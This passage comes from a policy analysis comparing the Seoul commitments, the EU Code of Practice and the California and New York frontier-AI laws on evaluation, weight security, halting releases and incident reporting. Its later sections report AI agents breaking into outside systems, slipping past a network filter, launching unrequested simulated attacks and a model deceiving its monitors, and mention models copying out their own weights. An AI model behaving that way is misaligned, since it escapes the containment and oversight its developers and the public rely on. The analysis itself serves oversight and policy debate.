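The evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models, and keep their own systems secure. They must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A firm with many clients could presumably charge a developer for its work and still qualify, but one that depended on a single developer for its income probably could not.

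The company must give these outsiders adequate access, information and time. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse requests. That version is useful because a test of the public one would mostly measure its refusals.

A company can rely on the exception for a failed search only if it started early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must also leave time for the evaluation itself. A company that planned to release a model on 1 June and give evaluators 20 business days would have to hand the model over by about 4 May and open its call by about 6 April, without allowing any time for contracts. If it finds no suitable evaluator, the company can still go ahead, but it must account for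 the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, and explain itself to the AI Office.

The exception is reasonable because few organisations can do this work, but it may be easy to invoke. The company decides who is qualified and sets the terms, so a low fee or a restrictive contract could cause the search to fail and the exception to apply. The Code compensates with a wider safety margin, but the company also chooses the size of that margin.

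After release, Measure 3.5 also requires a company to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning steps the models write out before they answer. The company must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. It can't sue evaluators or cut them off because of what they test or publish, as long as they follow some basic rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It can ask them to delay publishing a finding, but normally for no more than 30 business days. The closest equivalent in the Seoul text is a line in the opening list of good practices, where companies affirm that they will encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

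### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer may release a dozen versions of a model in a year, many of them smaller or cheaper than its best one. Having outsiders test each one would be expensive and reveal little, so the Code exempts a model from some duties if it is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model".

A model can serve as the reference if it has passed the full assessment and the company has sent a report on it to the AI Office. A model that reached the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve, even without that assessment. In both cases, the company must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The Code assumes that a company knows its own models well.

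The company then compares the new model with the reference, one risk at a time. The new model qualifies if it creates no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no known feature that would materially raise the risk. A model can therefore qualify on chemical weapons but not on cyber offence, in which case the company needs an outside evaluator only for cyber offence.

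The benchmark condition keeps a developer's most advanced new model out of the exemption, at least for the risks on which it has improved. But the company can disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies can also become the reference for the next one once its own assessment is complete. Over five or six releases, negligible gains could add up to a large one without an outside evaluator ever testing for that risk. The company would still have to find each model's risks acceptable, but it would be relying on its own tests.

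If a reference model loses its status, for instance because an incident shows that it was more dangerous than the company thought, the company has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped.

### Mitigations that survive an attack

The Code lets companies choose their safety mitigations but requires them to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Measure 5.1 lists examples, including removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first. Adversarial pressure includes jailbreaking, or writing prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and fine-tuning, or training the model further to remove its safeguards.

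The company must also consider how it releases the model. A filter on the developer's servers does nothing once people run the model themselves from downloaded weights. A developer that publishes weights would need measures that stay with the model, such as cleaner training data, and would need to check how well those measures withstand fine-tuning.

The more the company relies on a mitigation to call a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that mitigation. In the hospital example, the filter accounts for the whole drop from €80 million to €20 million, so the company would have to try seriously to get past it. Paragraph III of the Seoul commitments does not call for such a test.

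### Securing the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and remove its other safeguards. Measure 6.1 therefore requires a company to define a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop, including at least insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes such an external threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major cyberattack infrastructure already in place but no existing access to the company.

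The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors". The Code doesn't mention foreign intelligence services, which have far more than ten people and €1 million, so each company decides whether to expect them. A leading developer would find it hard to argue that they aren't interested. Insiders include AI models, and the company must guard against a model that copies its own weights out or sabotages the training of other models.

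Appendix 4 then lists objectives, each with at least one way to meet it. The table gives some of them.

| Objective | Listed measure |
| --- | --- |
| Keep track of every copy of the weights | Secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store them |
| Prevent access to stored weights | Encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys in dedicated hardware |
| Limit theft through software that can reach the weights | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output rates |
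| Guard against infiltrators | Background checks on staff and contractors who might get access |
| Keep a model from copying itself out | Isolated environments for running the model and its code |
| Detect intrusions | Monitoring tools on all networks and devices |

Under the Code, a company can replace a listed security measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, and it can phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable. The security duty ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief could download the better model instead. This exemption covers more models as open models improve, and it could include a developer's best model.

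### What the state laws require instead

Four of the ten framework topics in SB 53 concern assessing and reducing risk: mitigations in (a)(3), the review before deployment or extensive internal use in (a)(4), third-party assessment in (a)(5) and the security of unreleased weights in (a)(7). None of them requires a specific test, mitigation, evaluator or security measure. Under (a)(5), a company could write that it brings in third parties when it sees a need. When it released a model, its transparency report would have to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the company could lawfully report that none did.

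New York's legislature passed a firmer cybersecurity requirement before it adopted California's list. The original RAISE Act required a developer's safety protocol to include "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendment dropped that standard.

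The state may still develop its own ability to test models. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. But the amended act doesn't require developers to give anyone access to their models, so unless a company cooperates, the centre will have to test the publicly available versions with their safeguards on.

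The next table shows which texts require a company to act and which require it only to explain.

| Task | Seoul commitments | The Code | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assess a model before release | Act, by any method | Act, in set steps and to a set standard | Explain the approach; summarise assessments at release |
| Use outside evaluators | Consider their results "as appropriate" | Act, with two exceptions | Explain the approach; disclose how far they took part |
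| Apply mitigations | Explain | Act, and make them robust to attack | Explain |
| Secure unreleased weights | Explain; "invest in" safeguards | Act, using Appendix 4 or an equivalent | Explain |
| Reassess after release | Have a process for checking mitigations | Act, at least every six months for most top models | Review the framework yearly |

Even where the state laws ask only for an explanation, a company must then follow what it has written.

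### Internal use

A company may use a new model for months before releasing it, for example to write code or to help train and test other models. During that time the model may have fewer safeguards than the public version and more access to the company's systems.

Both state laws require a large frontier developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, by default every three months. In California, a developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows such a change only if the developer requests it and DIGIT agrees. According to a guide in the National Law Review, New York's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so the summary for January to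 March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

The public won't see these summaries, since both states exempt them from public records requests. California's statute lets officials send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. New York's office can share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

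The summaries matter most for models that a company never releases. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use never needs a transparency report. ML Strategies (2026) reads both laws as still covering such models. DWT describes New York's law as applying to developers who make their models available in the state, which would exclude internal-only models. The act's wording supports ML Strategies' reading, because it covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, even in part. It would not cover a model that a company built and used entirely in other states.

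The duty has a gap, though, because a company must summarise "any assessment" but no clause fixes how often it must make one. The framework must describe how the company assesses risk from internal use, but OpenAI's, for example, applies its processes to internal models only "in some cases". A company that assessed one internal model a year could have nothing to report in three of the four quarters. The laws also don't define "extensively", so the company decides when internal use is extensive enough to need a prior review.

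The Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the company itself, and under Measure 4.2 a company may use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The state laws have no such condition. But the Code requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market, and the company can wait until then to send the AI Office its report on the model.

Suppose a developer covered by all three sets of rules finishes training a model on 10 January 2027, gives it to 2,000 of its engineers and releases it on 1 July. New York would get summaries of any internal-use assessments by 30 April and 30 July, and California would get them on a similar schedule. The Code would require the company to determine in January that the risks were acceptable and to run light tests at its trigger points. The AI Office would probably know about the model from the notice that Article 52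 requires, but it might not receive a description of how the engineers had used it until July.

If the company decided in June not to release the model at all, that description would never be due. Article 55 might not apply to the model either, since the EU's rules depend on a company offering a model on the market. The state laws would still apply while the engineers kept using the model, and the company would still have to summarise any assessment it made.

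## The commitment to halt

Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments covers a company's decision whether to go ahead with a model after testing it and applying mitigations, and the Code has a close counterpart. American legislators twice wrote a stricter rule than either, but each time the rule was dropped after a governor objected to the bill.

### What paragraph IV promises

Paragraph IV, as AGORA reproduces it, contains three promises, each more costly than the one before:

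- to set out the process the company intends to follow if a model's risks reach a threshold
- to develop or deploy the model further only if the company assesses that the "residual risks", those left after mitigation, would stay below the thresholds
- "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model at all if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds

In the hospital example, the company's model would add €80 million a year in damage from cyberattacks, or €20 million with a filter. If the company had set its threshold at €30 million, it could release the model only with the filter. If the best filter anyone could build reduced the damage only to €45 million, the halt commitment would apply and the company would have to give up the model.

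A company will rarely have to admit that the commitment to halt applies. The commitment covers cases where mitigations "cannot" keep risks below the thresholds, and a company with an inadequate filter can say that a better one is six months away. It still has to hold the model back in the meantime, so the public gets much the same protection, but outsiders would find it hard to tell a halt from a long delay.

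The company could also raise its threshold to €50 million. The Seoul text has no rule against doing so while a finished model is waiting for release, as long as the company publishes its reasons.

The promise not to develop a dangerous model is harder to apply than the promise not to deploy one. To stop training, a company needs evidence before or during training that the finished model would be too dangerous. A company that tests only finished models would never have that evidence, and Paragraph I calls for earlier assessments only "as appropriate".

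The UK government's press release on the summit summarised paragraph IV as a commitment not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". This summary leaves out that the company itself decides what is sufficient.

Paragraph IV makes no exception for competition, and this strictness later became important. The promise applies even if a company expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model next month.

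### The Code's version

The experts who drafted the Code put its counterpart in Measure 4.2. According to Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, signatories will "only proceed" with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or if the company can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must do the following before it goes ahead:

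1. hold the model back, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary"
2. add safety or security mitigations
3. identify and analyse the risks again and make a new decision

Measure 4.2 is broader than paragraph IV. It explicitly covers a company's own use of a model, and it requires the company to act when it expects the model's risks to become unacceptable, even if they are still acceptable. It also clearly covers models already on the market. Paragraph IV may cover them too, since a company that keeps offering a model is arguably still deploying it, but its text doesn't mention withdrawal or recall.

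Withdrawing a model stops new customers from getting it, while recalling it takes it away from people who already have it. A developer can do both with a model that runs on its own servers. Neither measure can bring back weights that people have already downloaded, so a halt is fully effective for an open-weight model only if it comes before release.

The Code has no equivalent of Seoul's commitment not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds, and signatories never have to promise to abandon a model for good. In practice this makes little difference, because the Code bars a company from proceeding until it finds the risks acceptable. If no mitigation could make a model safe enough, the bar would last indefinitely.

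Restriction is the measure companies are most likely to use. Measure 5.1 counts staged access as a safety mitigation, so a company that can't justify a full release can often justify a limited one and expand access as monitoring results come in.

Under the Code, as under the Seoul commitments, the company makes the judgment using its own criteria and safety margin, but the Code requires it to justify that judgment to a regulator. Its report to the AI Office must also describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. The company does not have to wait for approval, so if the AI Office disagrees, it has to use its enforcement powers, perhaps after the model is already in use.

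### Development before release in the EU

Measure 4.2 covers development, but it is less clear whether the underlying law, the AI Act, does too. Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using a model. A recital of the Code similarly refers to measures along the whole lifecycle, including development before release. But Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it reaches the market.

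The most natural way to reconcile these provisions is that Article 55 applies once a company puts a model on the EU market, and then also covers how the company developed it. Suppose a company notices in March that a half-trained model is deceiving its monitors. It continues training without changes, fixes the problem in August and releases the model in September. Its report to the AI Office must describe how it decided to proceed with development, so the AI Office can ask in September about the March decision, though it probably could not have ordered the company to stop at the time.

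A signatory that kept training that model but never put it on the EU market would still have departed from Measure 4.2, but the AI Office would have no clear legal duty to enforce. Of the later rules, only the EU's Code of Practice includes a halt on development, and companies would mostly have to enforce that halt themselves.

### Two American bans

California's SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act both banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The table compares the bans with the other texts.

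| Text | What the company may not do | When | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul, paragraph IV | Develop or deploy the model | Mitigations can't keep risks below the company's thresholds | The company |
| The Code, Measure 4.2 | Develop, market or use the model | The company has not found the risks acceptable | The company, with reasons to the AI Office |
| SB 1047, section 22603(c) | Release the model, or use it except for training, evaluation or legal compliance | There is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court, in a dispute |
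| Original RAISE Act, section 1421(2) | Release the model, or use it with similar exceptions | Deployment would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court, in a dispute |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Nothing, unless its own framework forbids it | Depends on the framework | The company writes the rule; a court can enforce it |

The biggest difference is in the wording of the condition. Under the Seoul commitments and the Code, a company must stop if it concludes that the risk is too high. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required a developer to stop "if there is an unreasonable risk", so a developer that honestly but wrongly judged its model to be safe could have broken the law.

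The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists New York's ban under "strict liability", which means liability without fault. That label is a little strong, because a court would still have had to find the risk unreasonable, and a developer that had taken every sensible precaution would have had a better chance of avoiding that finding. But the ban had no good-faith exception, unlike SB 53's rule on misleading statements.

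The two bans covered different harms. SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Giving "precise instructions" for an attack was enough, even if the model didn't carry it out itself. The original RAISE Act covered cyberattacks only if the model acted without meaningful human intervention. Under the State of New York's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a harm caused by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

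Neither ban covered training, which SB 1047 addressed through other requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. It would also have had to write a safety protocol describing the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and follow it as written. The developer would have chosen these conditions itself, much as at Seoul, but the protocol would have had to be specific enough for a third party to readily check compliance.

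The original RAISE Act had no shutdown duty, but New York's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to block or end a release. The state could also have fined the company afterwards.

### Newsom's reasons and the replies

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not single out the bill's ban on release. His main objection was that the bill would miss small but dangerous models. He also complained that it ignored whether a company was using a model in a high-risk environment or for critical decisions, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

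His point about basic functions is stronger against the bill's paperwork than against the ban. A large model that only summarised emails would still have needed a safety protocol and yearly audits. But the ban would have applied only if the model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and a developer could have reduced that risk by limiting what the model did.

Newsom's reasons for the veto also do not explain why SB 53 has no ban, since he signed SB 53 even though it too goes by size and ignores whether a company uses a model for critical decisions. A better explanation is that the advice he commissioned after the veto emphasised transparency, and that Wiener, who sponsored both bills, wanted one that the governor would sign. Newsom later said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

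Wiener called the veto a "setback" for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 contains a more direct answer to Newsom's demand for evidence. It pointed out that if capabilities suddenly jumped, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible.

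The disagreement is partly about whether it is worse to regulate too early or too late. Newsom worried about burdening an industry over risks that nobody had measured. The problem with waiting is that the most convincing evidence of a catastrophic risk would be a catastrophe. Newsom accepted this in principle, writing that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

### Why New York dropped its ban

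Governor Hochul's stated reason, in the signing memorandum that DWT quotes, was that the bill's obligations were not specific enough. The ban is an obvious target for that complaint because developers have no fixed threshold for unreasonable risk.

But Hochul's memorandum also described the changes as "certain clarifications". The passage that Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces lists what the changes would add, including published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office. It doesn't mention that they would remove the state's ban on dangerous releases. Cooley confirms that the amendment removed it.

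The negotiations suggest that pressure to match SB 53 was another reason. Hochul opened them with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53, according to City & State (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cited a person familiar with the talks who said her version dropped the ban and the requirement for detailed safety standards. AI companies and start-ups had been urging her to follow SB 53 more closely. Lobbyists argued that state laws should be uniform to give the industry certainty, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

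Uniformity with California's law explains why the ban was dropped better than the ban's vague standard does. If vagueness had been the only problem, Hochul could have asked for a clearer standard, for example by having the new office define when a cyber capability was too dangerous to release. She may have thought no clearer standard was available, but she started from California's text, which contained no ban.

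Industry groups also objected to the bill on its merits. According to *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the AI Alliance Association argued that developers can't foresee every harm people might do with their products, and that companies would stop offering advanced models in New York. The first argument overstates what the ban required, since the ban covered only critical harm and the act held developers responsible for other people's conduct only when it was reasonably foreseeable. The argument is stronger for developers who publish their weights, because they can foresee that someone will remove the safeguards but can do little about it after release.

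Critics objected to the change as soon as it became public. Dayen reported in the American Prospect that people involved were "apoplectic" and that the changes weakened the bill in critical ways. An anonymous source complained in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that a law meant as a floor for AI regulation would "suddenly become the ceiling".

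The bill's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, presented the result as a success. Bores called the signing "a major victory", and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) described the act as "a new floor for AI safety". The sponsors had won stronger rules on reporting incidents than California's. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, was less positive, reporting that the technology industry had opposed the stronger guardrails the sponsors wanted and that the final text scaled back developers' obligations.

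New York and California now have the same legal minimum, which is higher than having no law. But neither state can use it to keep a dangerous model off the market if the company's own framework allows the model's release.

### What remains in the state laws

Topic (a)(4) of the framework is the part of SB 53 closest to paragraph IV. In AGORA's copy of the statute, this topic is the review of assessments and mitigations "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. The amended RAISE Act has the same topic.

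The clause requires a company to describe a review in its framework, which the company must then follow. It doesn't prescribe what should happen after the review, so a company could find its mitigations inadequate and release the model anyway, unless it had promised otherwise in its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 also doesn't require a company to mitigate a substantial catastrophic risk it identifies in a model already in use.

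New York's law has one rule that bars a company from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. According to New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT and pay its share of the office's costs. A company can therefore breach the rule by operating a safe model without the statement, or comply with it while keeping a dangerous model on the market.

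In California and New York, a halt rule applies only if a company writes one into its own framework, as OpenAI did. The rule is then enforceable, but the company can remove it by revising the framework.

Even then, the state may not be able to stop the release. The amended RAISE Act lets the attorney general sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments removed the original act's provision for injunctions, so the attorney general would need another legal basis to ask a court to take a model off the market. The $1 million maximum is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company the framework duty covers.

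### Anthropic's pause pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pause pledge much like Seoul's commitment to halt. According to Semafor's report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The case for such a condition is that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. If a rival is about to release a model with the same dangerous capability, a company that stops loses influence over the field, and the public faces much the same risk. The case against it is that it lifts the pledge when the pledge would matter most. Leading developers often release comparable models within months of each other, so a company could go years without a lead it considers significant.

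The new version is hard to square with paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments. A company that carries on because its rivals are close, although its mitigations can't keep the risk below its thresholds, is doing what paragraph IV rules out. Anthropic could defend itself in two ways:

- The Seoul text lets a company's approach evolve if it publishes its reasons, and Anthropic did. This would make the halt commitment something a company could withdraw from whenever it had an explanation.
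- Companies can base thresholds on "other relevant risk factors", which might include what competitors have already released. A threshold for added risk would then be harder to reach when rivals had equally capable models. But the company would have to write its thresholds that way, and the risk would have to come from models already available, since one that a rival might release next month adds nothing yet.

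Nobody has the job of deciding whether either defence works.

As a signatory to the Code, Anthropic must follow Measure 4.2 whatever its voluntary policy says, and the measure makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could try to justify acceptance criteria that took rivals' models into account, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that a risk was acceptable because someone else was already imposing it.

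SB 53 did not prevent the change, because the pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would not have prevented it either, but they would have made it matter less. Under either bill's ban, Anthropic would have had to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever its policy said. Its competitors would have had the same duty, at least for models offered in the state, which would have weakened the argument that a careful company only loses ground by stopping. The bans would not have replaced the whole pledge, because they covered release and use, and the pledge was about development.

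### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, was a more direct test of the rules on release. Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that it was treating Astra as its first model at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, and planned to give paying ChatGPT users and developers access within days. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

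None of the texts in force required OpenAI to keep Astra off the market because it had reached a threshold. Under the Seoul commitments, reaching a threshold triggered the process in paragraph IV, and OpenAI could go ahead if it assessed that the remaining risk was low enough. OpenAI considered its safeguards adequate, so the halt commitment did not apply.

The Code leads to a similar result if OpenAI offers Astra in the EU. Restricting the most dangerous capabilities to vetted testers is a clear example of Measure 5.1. Measure 4.2 applies not only when a model's risks are unacceptable but also when a company can foresee that they soon will be. OpenAI's announcement in August that it could not rule out the Critical level is good evidence that it could foresee this, and the company responded by pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The AI Office would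 still have to decide whether the safeguards justified the wider release that followed.

Evidence published after the release shows how much depended on those safeguards. The Next Web reported that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs. The tests don't show how the public version behaves with its classifiers on. But the model is acceptably safe only if the classifiers work, and OpenAI would have to show the AI Office that they withstand attempts to bypass them.

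SB 53 required only that OpenAI publish its transparency report and follow its own framework, under which OpenAI decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. To win a case, California's attorney general would probably need internal documents showing that OpenAI had found the remaining risk too high and released Astra anyway.

OpenAI made a stronger promise in the April 2025 version of its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It promised to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a standard for that level. The Seoul text also includes a halt on development, while the state laws don't. But OpenAI keeps this framework separate from its legal one, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules.

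Under either of the two abandoned bans, a judge would have had to decide a harder question, whether the restricted release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 fits the case better because it covered models that help people attack critical infrastructure. Under the original RAISE Act, the attorney general would have had to show a risk that Astra would commit serious crimes on its own, and the institute's finding about unrequested attacks would have been useful evidence. OpenAI could have pointed to its classifiers and limits on access under either ban, and it might well have won. Under the laws that replaced the bans, no American judge has to decide whether a release creates such a risk.

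### Did any rule require the pauses of 2026?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work several times. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Reuters, Axios and the Press Trust of India.

| Company and time | What stopped | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, early August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls | Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level |
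| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of training its latest models for deployment; its largest planned training run was on hold until 28 August | OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations; several weeks of training in its higher-risk environments | Its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations |
| OpenAI, late September | All other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot |

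Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments would have required a pause only if the risks had reached a company's own thresholds and the company lacked adequate mitigations. OpenAI may have been in that position in early August, when it thought Astra might be at its highest level. The later pauses followed incidents in which models escaped the environments meant to contain them. A company could treat such an escape as crossing a loss-of-control threshold only if it had defined the threshold that way.

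The Code comes closest to requiring the pauses. Both companies have signed it, and its specified risks include loss of control and cyber offence. Measure 4.2 applies to development, and a company whose agents keep escaping would struggle to argue that the risks of carrying on unchanged were acceptable. On that reading, the companies did in August and September what they had agreed to do. But the legal duty behind the measure is weak before release, so the AI Office probably could not have ordered OpenAI to stop a training run. The September pause also covered use, and the AI Office might have had more leverage over models OpenAI already offered in the EU.

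Neither state law required any of the pauses in training. SB 53's provisions on internal use don't require a company to stop using a model. The deployment ban in the original RAISE Act would not have required the pauses either, because it exempted training and evaluation. The shutdown provisions of SB 1047 might have. If OpenAI had written in its safety protocol that it would shut down training after an agent escaped, California could have enforced that promise.

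At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. SB 53 may have had some force here, since the company's California framework contains a rule about releases. If OpenAI had concluded that the remaining risk was above its acceptable level, releasing the model would have broken a promise that the attorney general could enforce. The law would not have stopped OpenAI from using the model internally, or from changing the framework before the release.

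## Disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers

A state can enforce a company's own rule on releases only if someone outside the company finds out that it broke the rule. In paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments, companies promise to be open with the public and to give trusted actors, such as their home governments, the details that are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish.

The list of good practices at the top of AGORA's copy adds a promise to report publicly what models can and can't do, and what people should and shouldn't use them for. Neither passage sets a deadline or applies to each new model separately, so a company could arguably keep both promises by updating a single page once a year.

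Under the Code, a company sends almost everything to the regulator and may publish very little, whereas under the two state laws it publishes a report on its website with each new model. The state receives little information about that model beyond what is public.

### Model Reports for the AI Office

Under Commitment 7 of the European Commission's Code, a company must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. The table compares the report's contents with what a large frontier developer must publish in California and New York.

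| Information about a new model | To the AI Office, under the Code | To the public, under the state laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training method and data | High-level description | None |
| Risk evaluations | All relevant results, with methods, scoring and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation | Summaries of the assessments and their results |
| Reasons for accepting the risks | Detailed justification | None |
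| Intended behaviour | Principles the model should follow, topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it gets before a conversation) | Intended uses and general restrictions on use |
| Outside testing | Evaluators' own reports, where available and not confidential | Extent of third-party involvement |
| What comes next | Plans for developing the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ | None |

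The sample outputs let the AI Office check whether the company has interpreted its own tests fairly. The report must also compare the risks the model poses with its safeguards in place to those it poses when its full capabilities are drawn out. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose release depended on its cyber classifiers, that comparison would show how much of the safety case relies on them.

A company must also tell the AI Office about discoveries that change the risks more generally, such as a new architecture that needs much less computing power, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. The state laws have no equivalent requirement, and a company would be reluctant to publish such discoveries.

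A company must send the AI Office the report by the day of release, redacted only where national security laws require it. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late. A company that released a model on 1 June 2027 would then have until 22 June, but it would have to tell the Office without delay why it accepted the risks.

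The Code requires companies to publish at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to deal with systemic risks. The company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It can skip the summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. The Code doesn't specify who judges whether publication is necessary, so the company makes the first decision. A company that releases the same model in the United States may have to publish a report there, which Europeans can also read.

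The Code also changes which government gets the details. The Seoul text refers to home governments, but Mistral AI is the only Seoul signatory based in the AI Office's jurisdiction. American companies therefore have to give the AI Office information about their models that neither California nor New York requires. Some of that information could get back to American authorities. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements with it.

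### Transparency reports and redactions

SB 53 requires a frontier developer of any size to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, including a way to contact the company, and large developers add the summaries in the table. A company can put all this in the system card or model card it would publish anyway. Cooley notes that the original RAISE Act did not require such a report and that the requirement New York later added mirrors California's.

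A company can redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) contains the same rule for New York.

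The Seoul test for withholding commercial secrets is harder to meet than California's. A Seoul signatory has to weigh the cost of disclosure to itself against the benefit to society, while a company in California only has to show that a redaction is necessary to protect a trade secret, however much the public would gain from the information. But readers of a redacted California document can see that something is missing and learn roughly what it was, whereas the Seoul text lets a company leave information out without mentioning it.

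Companies can easily avoid the rule on redactions, however, because the laws require only summaries. Suppose a company gives 30 people with no laboratory training a set of tasks related to biological weapons, and 12 of them finish with the model's help, compared with six in a group without it. If the company includes both figures in a document and blacks them out before publishing it, it has to justify the redaction. If it instead writes that "the model gave novices limited help, and our safeguards address the remaining risk", it omits the figures without redacting anything. Under the Code, the AI Office would get the figures and samples of the model's responses to the participants.

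A company that called a doubling "limited help" might break the ban on misleading statements. But somebody would have to know about the doubling to enforce the ban, and the company doesn't have to send the state the underlying assessment.

### Which incidents count

The Seoul commitments contain no duty to report incidents. The closest commitment is a promise, in the list of good practices, "to work toward information sharing".

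In both state laws the reportable event is a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois define it identically, and the text of New York's definition that IRMI, an insurance publisher, reproduces matches California's. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
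- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
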